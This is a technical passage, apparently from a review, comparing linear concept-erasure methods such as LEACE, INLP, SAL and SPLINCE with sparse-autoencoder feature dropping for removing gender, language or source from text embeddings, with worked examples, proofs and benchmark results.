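In the example, the variances of x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 2 and their covariance is 1, so u is proportional to (−1, 1). The score along u is x₂ − x₁, which depends only on gender. LEACE therefore subtracts only gender from x₂ and leaves the part that reflects profession. A female nurse moves from (1, 2) to (1, 1), and a male nurse moves from (1, 0) to the same point. Every embedding moves by 1, whereas mean projection moves two of them by 2 and leaves the other two unchanged. The mean squared change is 1 for LEACE and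 2 for mean projection.

The general formula, for a concept with any number of values, is

x → x − S^(1/2) P S^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Reading from the right, LEACE subtracts the overall average, then multiplies by S^(−1/2). This step, called whitening, rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction. P, which here stands for an ordinary perpendicular projection, keeps only the directions that covary with the concept. Multiplying by S^(1/2) undoes the whitening, and LEACE subtracts the result from the original embedding. (If S has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place.)

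Whitening makes the change minimal. Each new coordinate must be uncorrelated with the concept and otherwise stay as close as possible to the old coordinate. This is a least-squares regression problem, and its solution is a projection in which "perpendicular" means "uncorrelated". In the original embedding, perpendicular directions can be correlated, as x₁ and x₂ are. After whitening, perpendicular directions are uncorrelated, so an ordinary perpendicular projection solves the problem.

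How much the smaller change matters depends on what comes after the erasure. When Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech at every layer of several language models, SAL damaged the models' predictions considerably more than LEACE did. But Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that both methods lead to the same predictions if the developer trains a new linear head without regularisation.

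LEACE reduced gender prediction from BERT's embeddings of the biographies to chance by removing one direction. The head's accuracy across the 28 professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in the share whose profession it identified correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the head to the erased embeddings, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. One explanation is that LEACE equalises the average embeddings of all women and all men but not those of, for example, female and male surgeons, so a newly fitted head can still use gender differences within a profession.

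The guarantee also covers only the data used to fit the eraser. Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, fitted LEACE on part of each of six document collections and tested it on the rest. The unwanted concept was the document's language or source. They measured leakage by a linear probe's AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. LEACE lowered the AUC from almost exactly 1 to between 0.58 and 0.66. A developer therefore has to measure leakage on new data.

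### The case against probes

A probe trained to detect gender may also use profession, even when profession doesn't make it more accurate. In *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that this can happen even under conditions that favour the probe, where some coordinates of the embedding depend only on the concept, the others depend only on the task, and the concept's coordinates are enough to predict it perfectly.

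A probe for the concept may also use the task coordinates, because doing so can increase its margin, the distance from its boundary to the nearest training example. When a linear rule can separate the data perfectly, logistic regression moves towards the boundary with the largest margin as training continues. Suppose a probe uses only the concept's coordinates. If the task coordinates also predict the concept for the examples nearest its boundary, giving the task coordinates some weight moves those examples further from the boundary. The probe with the largest margin therefore uses both kinds of coordinate.

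A second example with four biographies shows how this affects INLP. The first coordinate now measures only gender, and the second measures only profession. The biographies of the female nurse and the male professor show weaker signs of gender than the other two.

| Biography | Original (gender, profession) | INLP, one round | Mean projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
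| Male professor | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Female professor | (3, −1) | (2, −2) | (0, −1) |
| Male nurse | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) | (0, 1) |

A probe that uses only the gender coordinate classifies everyone correctly with a margin of 1. A probe with equal weights on both coordinates also does so, with a margin of 1.41, the largest possible. One round of INLP therefore removes the direction (1, 1). This makes the female nurse and the male professor identical, so no head can distinguish their professions. The gender coordinate still separates the other two people, so the concept has not been removed.

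Kumar and colleagues show that later rounds cannot undo this damage. Each round shortens the embeddings as long as the new probe finds a direction that earlier rounds did not remove, so enough rounds can reduce them to zero. They also prove that, under similar conditions, when adversarial training uses a linear layer on top of a frozen encoder, some layer that still uses the concept gives the adversary the same accuracy as a layer that has removed it, and gives the head a larger margin. With further assumptions about the hardest examples, training favours the layer that uses the concept.

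To test this on real networks, they started from heads that did not use the concept at all. They obtained these by training only on examples with one value of the concept. A good removal method should leave such a head's predictions alone. They used three real datasets and an artificial one:

- **MultiNLI:** whether one sentence contradicts another, with negation words such as "never" as the unwanted concept.
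- **Twitter-PAN16:** whether a tweet mentions another user, with the author's gender as the concept.
- **Twitter-AAE:** a tweet's sentiment, with the author's race as the concept.
- **Synthetic text:** whether a sentence contains a number word such as "fifteen", with the sentence's length as the concept.

For each dataset, the experiments varied how often the concept and the task label agreed, from 50% of examples (no correlation) to 100%. On the artificial data, INLP eventually reduced the head's accuracy to 50%, the level of random guessing, at every level of correlation. On MultiNLI it did so at every level except 50%, and on the two Twitter datasets accuracy fell below 60%. Accuracy fell faster when the correlation was higher. The head stayed frozen in these runs, so part of the drop may come from a mismatch between the old head and the edited embeddings rather than from lost information.

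Stopping early did not solve the problem. On the artificial data with 80% agreement, accuracy began to drop around the seventh round. By then, INLP had made the head depend on a concept it had previously ignored. Changing the length of a sentence changed the head's predicted probability by about 25%, more than before INLP started.

For adversarial training, Kumar and colleagues used a spuriousness score that compares accuracy on the examples that break the usual pattern, such as male nurses:

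score = |1 − (accuracy of the head) / (accuracy of a head that ignores the concept)|

If a head classifies 63% of these examples correctly and a head that ignores the concept classifies 90% correctly, the score is 0.3. Adversarial training lowered the score on MultiNLI but left it well above zero. It brought no significant improvement on the other three datasets. A head that had ignored negation began to use it after adversarial training.

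Kumar and colleagues also argue that a fresh probe's success does not show that removal has failed. If profession correctly predicts gender for 80% of people, a probe can reach 80% accuracy from profession alone, even if every other trace of gender is gone. This does not undermine Elazar and Goldberg's results, because the task label in their balanced data revealed nothing about the author.

### What averages fix and what they don't

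Mean projection, SAL and LEACE avoid the problem with margins because they don't train a probe. In the second example, the women average (2, 0) and the men (−2, 0), so δ points along the gender coordinate alone. Mean projection removes that coordinate and leaves profession intact. All three methods also finish in one step, and for a concept with k values they remove at most k − 1 directions. In the BERT experiment on parts of speech, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360.

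These methods do not solve the problem of correlation in the data. Suppose that 90% of the women in the second example are nurses and 90% of the men are professors. The women then average (1.2, 0.8) and the men (−1.2, −0.8), so δ has a large component along profession. If all the women are nurses and all the men are professors, δ is (2, 2), and removing it moves everyone to (0, 0). No formula that guards gender can leave the profession coordinate unchanged if women and men differ on it on average, because a linear predictor could use it to predict gender.

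One response is to give up the guarantee. In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) train a probe for the concept and a probe for the task together, requiring their weight vectors to be perpendicular. They set aside the task direction and repeat until no task information is left. They then find the concept direction, which should be free of task features, and remove only that. This method relies on concept and task information lying in roughly perpendicular directions. A later method, SPLINCE, keeps the guarantee and also preserves the covariance between the embedding and the task label.

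Removing information that only a non-linear predictor can use is harder, and *MUtE* (2026) describes the general case as an open problem. Work on this problem has returned to using trained classifiers. *MANCE* (Avitan and Goldberg, 2026) changes embeddings step by step using signals from a classifier that predicts the concept. It restricts each step to directions in which embeddings of real inputs vary, to protect other information. This may limit the damage, but the classifier could still respond to features that are only correlated with the concept.

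### Erasure without concept labels

All these methods need labels for the concept, but only while the developer fits the eraser. LEACE then applies the same formula to every new embedding, labelled or not. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) points out that this makes linear erasure practical for collections in which only some documents have labels. Often the developer has no labels at all, for example because they never collected people's gender or aren't allowed to.

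Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, replace the labels with what people write about themselves. Their task is to predict whether users of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, will find an answer helpful. The unwanted concepts are properties of the person who wrote it. For each answer, a language model produces an embedding x of the question and answer and an embedding h of the author's profile text. The method, H-SAL, then computes

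Ω = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢhᵢᵀ

H-SAL uses SAL's covariance table, with the profile's coordinates in place of the concept's values. It removes the 50 directions in x that covary most strongly with the profiles. It doesn't use labels for gender or country, and one edit covers all the concepts.

Shao and colleagues tested five concepts on four sites and averaged the results over three language models. For each group of authors, they calculated the share of helpful answers that the head classified as helpful, and they measured bias by how much this share varied between groups. On Stack Overflow, the programming site, the gap between countries was 11.5 points without a remedy, 3.4 with label-based SAL and 2.0 with H-SAL. Across the 20 combinations of concept and site, H-SAL had the smaller gap in 13, SAL in 5, and they tied in 2. Removing 50 random directions changed little.

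However, H-SAL's accuracy was 0.2 to 3.8 points lower than SAL's in all 20 combinations. It removes many more directions, since SAL can remove only one for a two-valued concept. Some of those directions probably represent the subject of the answer. In one of the paper's examples, an author whose profile mentions the programming language C# answers a question about C#. H-SAL cannot distinguish this legitimate link from an unwanted one. It also fails if the profiles don't reveal the concept. On the site about English usage, it reduced the gap between more and less active users from 9.6 to only 6.5 points, while SAL reduced it to 3.6.

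A developer who can name the unwanted concept can describe it in words instead of labelling examples of it. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Using Latent Space Geometry*, use written prompts to represent concepts as reference points among the embeddings, then project out each text's deviation associated with those points. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, this improved worst-group accuracy by more than 20% over ordinary training. *PRISM* (2025) automates the descriptions for models that handle both images and text. It prompts a language model for irrelevant attributes that might go with each label, generates descriptions of scenes containing them, and learns a projection that removes their influence.

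Kiepura and colleagues divide the embeddings into clusters and give LEACE the cluster numbers as labels, instead of using profiles or descriptions. On Swiss legal texts in German, French and Italian, the clusters matched the languages so closely that the result was as good as with real labels, with an AUC of 0.577 in both cases. On documents about US Supreme Court cases from three sources, the result depended on the embedding model. With MiniLM, the clusters had almost nothing to do with the source, and the AUC was 0.950, compared with 0.611 for real labels. Clustering picks up whatever divides the embeddings most clearly, which may be a document's language but is unlikely to be the gender of the person in a biography.

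## When do dropping, penalising and erasing amount to the same thing?

For a linear head, dropping, penalising and erasing can all amount to requiring the weights θ to be perpendicular to some direction. Projecting that direction out of every embedding has the same effect. The methods therefore differ mainly in which direction they remove. They remove the same one if the unwanted concept is uncorrelated with everything else in the training data; otherwise, the directions can differ greatly. Wu and colleagues' version of dropping is an exception, because it can leave part of a direction in place.

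### Removing a direction and forbidding it

Take a direction v of length 1. Every embedding splits into a part along v and a part x⊥ perpendicular to it:

x = (v·x)v + x⊥

The head's score splits in the same way:

θ·x = (v·x)(θ·v) + θ·x⊥

If training constrains θ to be perpendicular to v, so that θ·v = 0, the first term vanishes and the score is θ·x⊥. The head gives the same score if the developer first projects v out of the embedding. Conversely, a head trained on x⊥ may have some weight along v, but that weight never affects the score, so the developer can set it to zero. The two methods therefore allow exactly the same scoring functions. The same argument works for several directions, with x⊥ perpendicular to all of them.

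A penalty β|θ·v| has the same effect as requiring θ·v = 0 once β is large enough. Moving θ a small step along v lowers the cross-entropy loss by at most the size of the step times the average of |v·x|, because the head's error on any example is at most 1. If β exceeds that average, moving θ·v away from zero raises the penalty by more than it lowers the cross-entropy, so the total loss is lowest where θ·v is exactly zero.

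### The same-subspace theorem

Methods for removing v can differ in how far they move an embedding along v, as mean projection and LEACE do. Holstege and colleagues prove that if two projections turn the same set of directions into zero, and the developer retrains a head without regularisation on the output of each, the two heads give the same prediction for every input.

To see why, let A and B be the two projections. If A sends two embeddings to the same point, their difference lies in the removed directions. B also maps those directions to zero, so it sends the two embeddings to the same point too. The same holds with A and B swapped, so an invertible linear map F takes A's output to B's. For any weights θ_A on A's output, the weights θ_B = (F⁻¹)ᵀθ_A on B's output give every input the same score. Both heads therefore have the same minimum loss, and if only one set of weights reaches it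 for each head, their predictions must match.

Mean projection, SAL, LEACE and SPLINCE all remove the directions in which the embedding covaries with the concept. After retraining without regularisation, they are therefore all equivalent to one rule for the head:

θ·Cov(x, z) = 0

This is Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint with the threshold set to zero. A developer who only wants to control one retrained head could impose this constraint instead of erasing the concept.

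The theorem doesn't hold for a head that stays frozen, because θ can't adjust to the new embeddings. It also fails with regularisation, because a projection that shrinks the useful part of the embedding forces the head to use larger weights, which increase the regularisation term. Stopping training early has a similar effect. Finally, cross-entropy has no minimum if the head can classify the training data perfectly, because larger weights always reduce the loss further.

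The differences after retraining are often small. On biographies where gender strongly predicted whether someone was a professor, Holstege and colleagues found that SPLINCE's advantage over LEACE and SAL shrank as they weakened the L2 penalty. At the weakest penalty, they could not distinguish the advantage from zero. On the full set of 28 professions, the frozen head's accuracy was 78.4% with SAL and 81.1% with either LEACE or SPLINCE. Retraining brought all three to between 81.5% and 81.6%, even with regularisation.

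*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) compared LEACE and SPLINCE on four datasets, using validation data each time to choose the strength of an L2 penalty. The two methods had the same worst-group accuracy to two decimal places on three datasets. On the fourth, biographies of surgeons and nurses, LEACE scored 59.47% and SPLINCE 58.98%.

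### One concept, three directions

The following example is an illustration, not data. Let g be 1 for a woman and −1 for a man, and let m be 1 for a nurse and −1 for a professor. Both genders and both jobs are equally common, and 90% of people fit the pattern of female nurses and male professors, which gives g and m a correlation of 0.8. The embedding has two coordinates:

x = g·(1, 0) + m·(0.6, 0.8) = (g + 0.6m, 0.8m)

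A head could compute the job exactly as 1.25 times the second coordinate, without using gender. Real embeddings are noisier. If each coordinate also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, the best least-squares head has an average score of 0.72m + 0.25g, so it also uses gender to predict the job.

There are three natural candidates for "the gender direction":

- **The decoder direction** is (1, 0), the vector that gender adds to the embedding. An SAE that had learned gender and job separately would have this direction in its dictionary.
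- **The probe's weights** point along (0.8, −0.6). Without noise, gender equals the first coordinate minus 0.75 times the second, so a gender probe subtracts the job's contribution. INLP removes this direction.
- **The covariance direction** is (1.48, 0.64). The covariance of gender with the first coordinate is 1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 1.48, and with the second it is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. LEACE and its relatives remove this direction.

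Projecting out any of them leaves a single number for the head to use. The table shows that number without noise, and its correlations with job and gender in the training data and in a balanced test set.

| Direction removed | What remains | Job, training | Gender, training | Job, balanced | Gender, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder (1, 0) | 0.80m | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Probe (0.8, −0.6) | 1.00m + 0.60g | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
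| Covariance (1.48, 0.64) | 0.50m − 0.40g | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.78 | −0.62 |

Removing the decoder direction leaves only the job. The result still correlates 0.8 with gender in training, simply because the jobs themselves do.

One round of INLP is the worst at hiding gender, because the direction that best predicts gender differs from the direction in which gender shifts the embedding.

Removing the covariance direction leaves a multiple of m − 0.8g. In the training data, 0.8g is the best linear guess of the job from gender, so the remainder is the part of the job that gender doesn't predict. Subtracting 0.8g lowers the nurse score for women. In training, this exactly offsets the effect of most women being nurses. A balanced test set has no such correlation to offset, so women score 0.8 lower than men on average.

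The example also illustrates the same-subspace theorem. After mean projection, the embedding is about 0.5(m − 0.8g) along one direction. After LEACE it is (m − 0.8g) along another, and after SPLINCE it is about 4.5(m − 0.8g) along a third. A head trained without regularisation rescales its weights and makes the same predictions from all three. For the same scores, an L2 penalty is about four times as large after mean projection as after LEACE.

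### Gender with the opposite sign

Without noise, the reversed use of gender does not lower accuracy. The remaining number is 0.10 for female nurses, 0.89 for male nurses, −0.10 for male professors and −0.89 for female professors, so a cut-off at zero still classifies every job correctly. But female nurses and male professors, the two groups that fit the pattern, are now only 0.10 from the cut-off. With the same noise as before, the head misclassifies 37% of these two groups and almost none of the others. After the decoder direction is removed, it misclassifies 0.4% of every group.

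Pont and Garth's results for surgeons and nurses appear to show the same reversal, with the worst-served group changing from female surgeons to male surgeons after gender was erased. Before any remedy, worst-group accuracy was 78.77%, which, given the sizes of the four groups, matches only 397 correct out of 504 female surgeons. After LEACE, it was 59.47%, which matches only 1,721 correct out of 2,894 male surgeons.

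The example also shows how a linear leakage test can mislead. After the decoder direction is removed, a linear probe can still guess gender correctly for 90% of people in the training data, but only from their job. After the covariance direction is removed, a linear probe trained with cross-entropy learns nothing about gender, but the four groups still have four different values, so a non-linear predictor can identify everyone's gender. A developer who compared only linear leakage would therefore choose to remove the covariance direction, even though this leaves more information about gender in the embeddings.

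These results depend on the correlation r between gender and job. The covariance direction is (1 + 0.6r, 0.8r). Removing it leaves a multiple of m − rg, so nothing remains if r = 1. If r = 0, the covariance direction is (1, 0), the same as the decoder direction, and only the job remains. In this case, projecting out the sparse feature, banning the head from using it and erasing gender with LEACE all give the same retrained head. INLP still removes (0.8, −0.6), and would agree with the others only if the directions for gender and job were also perpendicular.

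### Subtracting only positive activations

So far, dropping has meant projecting out the whole direction. Wu and colleagues instead subtract an unwanted feature only where it is active. Because their SAE encodes and decodes with the same direction, the activation for (1, 0) is the first coordinate, or zero if that is negative. Subtracting it leaves

min(0, g + 0.6m)

in the first coordinate. This is 0 for all women, −0.4 for male nurses and −1.6 for male professors. A cut-off at −0.2 therefore still identifies everyone's gender, and the coordinate's correlation with gender falls only from 0.97 to 0.95. The subtraction has removed the differences among women and left the difference between women and men.

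Dropping a second feature in the opposite direction, (−1, 0), would fix this. It is active when the first coordinate is negative, so the two subtractions together remove the coordinate completely. This works only if the SAE has learned such a feature and the judge marks both as unwanted. Keeping only the 20 largest activations also leaves behind any trace of gender too weak to rank among them. In general, Wu and colleagues' subtraction equals a projection only if the unwanted directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and no embedding has a negative component along any of them.

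An SAE with a separate encoder can do better. If the encoder computes the activation as the first coordinate minus 0.75 times the second, plus 1, the activation equals g + 1, which is 2 for women and 0 for men. Dropping the feature then subtracts g + 1 times (1, 0) and leaves (0.6m − 1, 0.8m), which contains all of the job information and no gender information. Dropping can therefore work very well when the activation tracks the concept accurately, which may be one reason it succeeded for Marks and colleagues.

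The weight penalty closes the gap, whatever the encoder does. The score after dropping is

θ·x₊ = θ·x − (sum of aⱼ(θ·wⱼ) over the unwanted features)

If every alignment θ·wⱼ is zero, whatever the subtraction left behind does not affect the head's scores. The sum is then zero too, so dropping changes no score and the developer could leave it out. If the alignments are small, dropping changes scores only a little. At β = 3, the absolute alignments of the best head add up to at most 0.23, so dropping can shift a score by at most 0.23 times the largest activation.

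This suggests another possible explanation for why dropping alone gained almost nothing in Wu and colleagues' ablation. The unwanted features may still have had a direct influence, because the subtraction removed only part of them.

### What a ban does to indirect influence

Wu and colleagues meant the penalty to limit indirect influence as well, but it does so only where the features' directions overlap, as the case of "she" and "Alice" showed. In the example, a head with weights (0, 1) receives no penalty, although its score, 0.8m, has a correlation of 0.8 with gender.

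The job direction (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of 0.6 with the gender direction, so the ban leaves the head with 0.8 of the job direction's length, and the job becomes a little harder to detect in noise. If the job direction were (0, 1), the ban would remove none of that length, and the score would correlate with gender exactly as before.

Whether this is a fault depends on why the developer wants to remove the concept. If the aim is to classify jobs accurately on new data, the head should use m, however strongly it correlates with gender. It should not use a first name that reveals gender, but banning only the gender direction may not prevent this. If the aim is to give women and men the same average score, the developer needs the covariance direction and has to accept its side effect.

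Banning both directions would rule out the reversed use of gender as well as the correlation. In the example, the two directions span the whole plane, so only θ = 0 satisfies both bans. In a real embedding, the head would have to use evidence about the job whose combined score didn't differ on average between women and men.

The gap between the two directions also matters for privacy, because a linear probe may still recover the concept after a developer removes decoder directions. Kiepura and colleagues found that leakage barely fell when they removed them.

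### More features than dimensions

A strict ban on unwanted features restricts the classifier little when the list is short. Ten features remove at most ten of the 4,096 dimensions in Wu and colleagues' embeddings. But a list drawn from their 65,536 features could be long enough to force θ to zero, and the penalty can then only be a compromise that shrinks some weights more than others.

A small case shows how. Suppose the embedding has two coordinates, and eight unwanted features point along the first and two along the second. The penalty is

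β(8|θ₁| + 2|θ₂|)

A strict ban would rule out both coordinates. With a moderate β, weight on the first coordinate is penalised four times as heavily as weight on the second, so the head uses the first only if it is much more informative. The shrinkage is selective because the unwanted features cluster in one direction.

Without clusters, a long list loses almost all its selectivity. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.0125. In the table, the unwanted directions are assumed to be random and of length 1. The table compares the penalties, before multiplying by β, for two heads of length 1, one pointing along a random direction and the other along a feature on the list.

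| Unwanted features | Random direction | Direction on the list | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 | 1.11 | 8.9 |
| 400 | 4.99 | 5.97 | 1.20 |
| 40,000 | 499 | 500 | 1.002 |

With ten features, the head is penalised nine times as heavily for using an unwanted direction as for using any other. With 40,000, the difference is only 0.2%, and the penalty does little more than penalise the length of θ in general. A developer who wants to suppress particular features would therefore do better to penalise a short list, such as the unwanted features with the largest effect on an ordinary head.

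Such a penalty would also be very large. At β = 3, it would add about 1,500 to the loss for each unit of θ's length. With two equally common classes, each unit of length near θ = 0 lowers the cross-entropy loss by at most a quarter of the distance between the classes' average embeddings. The head would therefore stay at zero unless those averages were about 6,000 apart, which is very unlikely for Mistral's embeddings. Yet Wu and colleagues' head scored best at β = 3 and clearly learned something. Their list may have been much shorter or more clustered than assumed here, their code may scale the penalty down, or training may have stopped well before the loss reached its minimum. In each case the strength of the penalty depends on more than β, so anyone applying the method to a different dictionary would have to choose β again.

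## Which methods do better when they are tested side by side?

Few experiments test sparse-feature methods and concept erasure on the same data, and none appears to do so with a trained classifier head. The fullest comparison measured how well documents could be searched and clustered after a concept was removed. LEACE with labels did best, and sparse features had no clear advantage over cruder methods that also need no labels. However, the ranking depends on the measure, and the two benchmarks that SAE researchers use for this purpose have proved unreliable.

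### What leakage and utility miss

Researchers usually measure leakage by training a new linear probe on the edited embeddings. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, is a stricter test because it can combine the coordinates in more complicated ways. But if an MLP fails to recover the concept, a larger one trained on more data might still succeed. Kumar and colleagues also pointed out that a probe can succeed merely by predicting gender from profession.

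Measuring leakage doesn't show what else a method has destroyed. For example, setting every embedding to zero removes all leakage, but also all useful information. Researchers therefore also measure utility, such as a classifier head's worst-group accuracy or how often a search finds the right document. They need both measures because utility can improve greatly while the concept remains as easy to predict as before.

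### SCR and TPP

SAE researchers have two further measures, both derived from SHIFT. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a head trained on skewed data, such as male professors and female nurses. It drops a fixed number of features and calculates how much of the lost accuracy comes back on a balanced test set:

SCR = (A_after − A_before) / (A_best − A_before)

A_before and A_after are the head's accuracies before and after dropping the features, and A_best is the accuracy of a head trained directly on the intended concept. For SHIFT on Pythia-70M, these accuracies were 61.9%, 88.5% and 93.0%, so the score would be (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86.

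Karvonen and colleagues choose features by their attribution either to the skewed head, with a language model filtering the list, or to a probe for the unwanted concept. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) uses the probe and notes that the head is not retrained afterwards. Without retraining, a successful removal can look like a failure. For SHIFT on Gemma-2-2B, most of the gain in accuracy came from retraining, so SCR would be only about 0.3.

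Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) needs no skewed data. It trains one probe for each of several classes, such as professions, then drops the features most important to one probe and measures the damage to all of them:

TPP = (average accuracy lost by the targeted probe) − (average accuracy lost by the other probes)

If dropping the "nurse" features lowers the nurse probe's accuracy by 25 points and the other probes' accuracy by 3 points on average, those features contribute 0.22 to the score. A high score means the SAE keeps the classes in separate features.

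Karvonen and colleagues found that two newer kinds of SAE scored higher on both SCR and TPP than the standard kind with an L1 penalty. These were TopK SAEs, which keep only the largest activations, and JumpReLU SAEs, which set activations below a learned threshold to zero. On SCR, these newer SAEs did best with 20 to 100 active features per token. Scores with and without the language model's filter had a correlation of 0.81 for SCR and 0.88 for TPP, so the filter made little difference to the ranking.

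*SAEBench* adopted both measures, but *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) later found serious problems with them. Chanin first scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. The SAE has about 65,000 features and was trained on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

| Measure | Features dropped | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 10 | 0.174 | 0.031 |
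| SCR | 500 | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP | 50 | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.345 | 0.039 |

The last column shows how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be reliable. For TPP with 50 features, this gap is almost as large as the score itself.

Chanin then scored SAEs at many points during training. With 500 features dropped, both measures fell as training went on, as if training made the SAEs worse. Karvonen and colleagues had found that scores rose on average, but they trained on about 200 million tokens and Chanin on 1.5 billion, so the decline may begin only after more than 200 million tokens.

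The last test used synthetic embeddings, whose true features are known. A perfect SAE, built from those features, scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained ones when 10 features were dropped. With 500 dropped, better SAEs tended to score worse (the rank correlation between score and true quality was −0.64). This may be because a perfect SAE needs only one feature for the unwanted concept, so a rule that drops 500 features also drops 499 others. Chanin advises against using either measure.

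This casts doubt on small differences in published scores. Brzozowski and Chung report that their aligned SAEs beat standard ones on SCR at every sparsity level on Pythia-160M. On Gemma-2-2B, the standard SAEs were worse when many features were active and marginally better when few were, though the marginal difference could easily be noise.

Even a reliable SCR score would not show whether dropping features works better than erasure, because the benchmark ranks SAEs against one another and doesn't include LEACE or any other eraser. Karvonen and colleagues say they did not aim to improve on existing erasure methods.

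### Language and source in document collections

Kiepura and colleagues compare the two families on their six document collections, where the unwanted concept is language or source. For example, searching Swiss court decisions with a German text mostly returns other German texts, even if the closest match is in French.

Their sparse-feature method, SAE-LEACE, uses no labels for the concept. It has four steps:

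1. Train an SAE with 3,072 features on the collection's embeddings, which have 384 coordinates.
2. Divide the embeddings into clusters, and select the 32 features whose activity is most informative about which cluster a document belongs to.
3. Calculate the dot product of each embedding with each of the 32 decoder directions.
4. Give those 32 numbers to LEACE as the concept to erase.

The alternatives are LEACE with true labels, LEACE with cluster numbers as labels (k-means LEACE), and principal component analysis (PCA), which removes the direction in which the embeddings vary most.

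Each cell in the table gives the AUC of a linear probe for the unwanted concept, followed by utility. A lower AUC is better, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. For the first four collections, utility is the share of searches that return the matching document in the top ten. For policy documents, it measures how well clusters match topics. The last collection has no utility measure.

| Method | Swiss court decisions | Swiss laws | News articles | US Supreme Court cases | Policy documents | Bills and tweets |
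|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0.999 / 0.492 | 1.000 / 0.784 | 1.000 / 0.597 | 0.999 / 0.626 | 1.000 / 0.242 | 1.000 / – |
| PCA, one direction | 0.906 / 0.897 | 0.911 / 0.950 | 0.927 / 0.811 | 0.882 / 0.721 | 0.892 / 0.318 | 0.678 / – |
| k-means LEACE | 0.577 / 0.969 | 0.644 / 0.981 | 0.797 / 0.814 | 0.699 / 0.787 | 0.879 / 0.320 | 0.612 / – |
| SAE-LEACE | 0.615 / 0.916 | 0.672 / 0.938 | 0.699 / 0.811 | 0.727 / 0.770 | 0.713 / 0.263 | 0.653 / – |
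| LEACE with labels | 0.577 / 0.969 | 0.644 / 0.981 | 0.649 / 0.877 | 0.615 / 0.800 | 0.658 / 0.352 | 0.609 / – |

LEACE with labels had the best score, or tied for it, in every column. SAE-LEACE always had lower utility than k-means LEACE. It leaked less than k-means LEACE on news articles and policy documents, but more on the other four collections.

However, SAE-LEACE was more dependable across embedding models. On Supreme Court summaries from two sources, k-means LEACE did almost nothing for seven of ten models, because the clusters did not match the sources. SAE-LEACE lowered the AUC by 0.13 to 0.28 on all ten. This consistency is an advantage because a developer without labels cannot check whether the clusters match the unwanted concept.

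Removing a concept from one collection could also damage the embeddings for other uses. *The Medium Is Not the Message*, which supplied the design for LEACE with labels, found no loss on a standard set of unrelated tasks. When Kiepura and colleagues applied their erasers to five other legal search tasks, SAE-LEACE lowered a search-quality score by 0.007 to 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1. Erasers that removed only a few directions generally had smaller effects.

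### What made SAE-LEACE work

SAE-LEACE uses the features' directions only to choose what LEACE erases, so it doesn't drop features in the usual sense. Kiepura and colleagues therefore tested the method on the Swiss court decisions and the Supreme Court cases, changing one part at a time. Each cell gives the AUC of a linear probe, the AUC of an MLP, and the share of successful searches.

| What they removed | Swiss court decisions | US Supreme Court cases |
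|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.999 / 0.999 / 0.492 | 0.999 / 0.999 / 0.626 |
| The 32 decoder directions | 0.998 / 0.999 / 0.894 | 0.995 / 0.996 / 0.746 |
| The same directions, adjusted for covariance | 0.616 / 0.838 / 0.914 | 0.727 / 0.796 / 0.774 |
| SAE-LEACE with 32 random features | 0.630 / 0.842 / 0.909 | 0.742 / 0.814 / 0.772 |
| SAE-LEACE with 32 random non-SAE directions | 0.819 / 0.913 / 0.923 | 0.887 / 0.916 / 0.771 |
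| PCA, as large a change as SAE-LEACE | 0.600 / 0.817 / 0.882 | 0.677 / 0.756 / 0.774 |
| LEACE with labels | 0.577 / 0.923 / 0.969 | 0.615 / 0.880 / 0.800 |

After projecting out the 32 decoder directions, a linear probe could still predict language almost perfectly, because language also affects many of the remaining 352 dimensions. Searches still improved from 49% to 89%. Presumably the projection shrank the differences between languages enough for content to mostly determine the search results, whereas a probe can magnify whatever differences remain.

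The adjustment multiplies each decoder direction by the covariance matrix of the embeddings, producing a covariance direction like the one in the nurses and professors example. Projecting out the adjusted directions leaves nothing correlated with the original 32 components. Because those components track language closely, this also removes most of the linear information about language. The projection removes the same subspace as SAE-LEACE and gives almost identical results.

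The choice of features mattered little. Using random features instead raised the linear AUC on the Swiss decisions from 0.616 to only 0.630, and selecting features with the true language labels didn't lower it. Random directions from outside the dictionary did much worse, so the SAE had learned something useful. But random selection is a weak control here because the researchers considered only features that were active in 2% to 98% of documents. That left between 64 and 200 features, so a random 32 is between a sixth and a half of the pool. With larger pools, selected features had a clearer advantage over random ones.

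SAE-LEACE changes 32 dimensions, so comparing it with the removal of one principal component (PCA) is unfair. Kiepura and colleagues therefore removed between 18 and 23 components, enough to move the embeddings as far as SAE-LEACE did on average. This version of PCA leaked less than SAE-LEACE in all six comparisons, although the difference for news articles was within the margin of error. Its utility was lower in three comparisons, similar in two and higher in one. The SAE may therefore preserve content somewhat better in some collections, but it did not remove more of the unwanted concept than PCA, a much simpler method.

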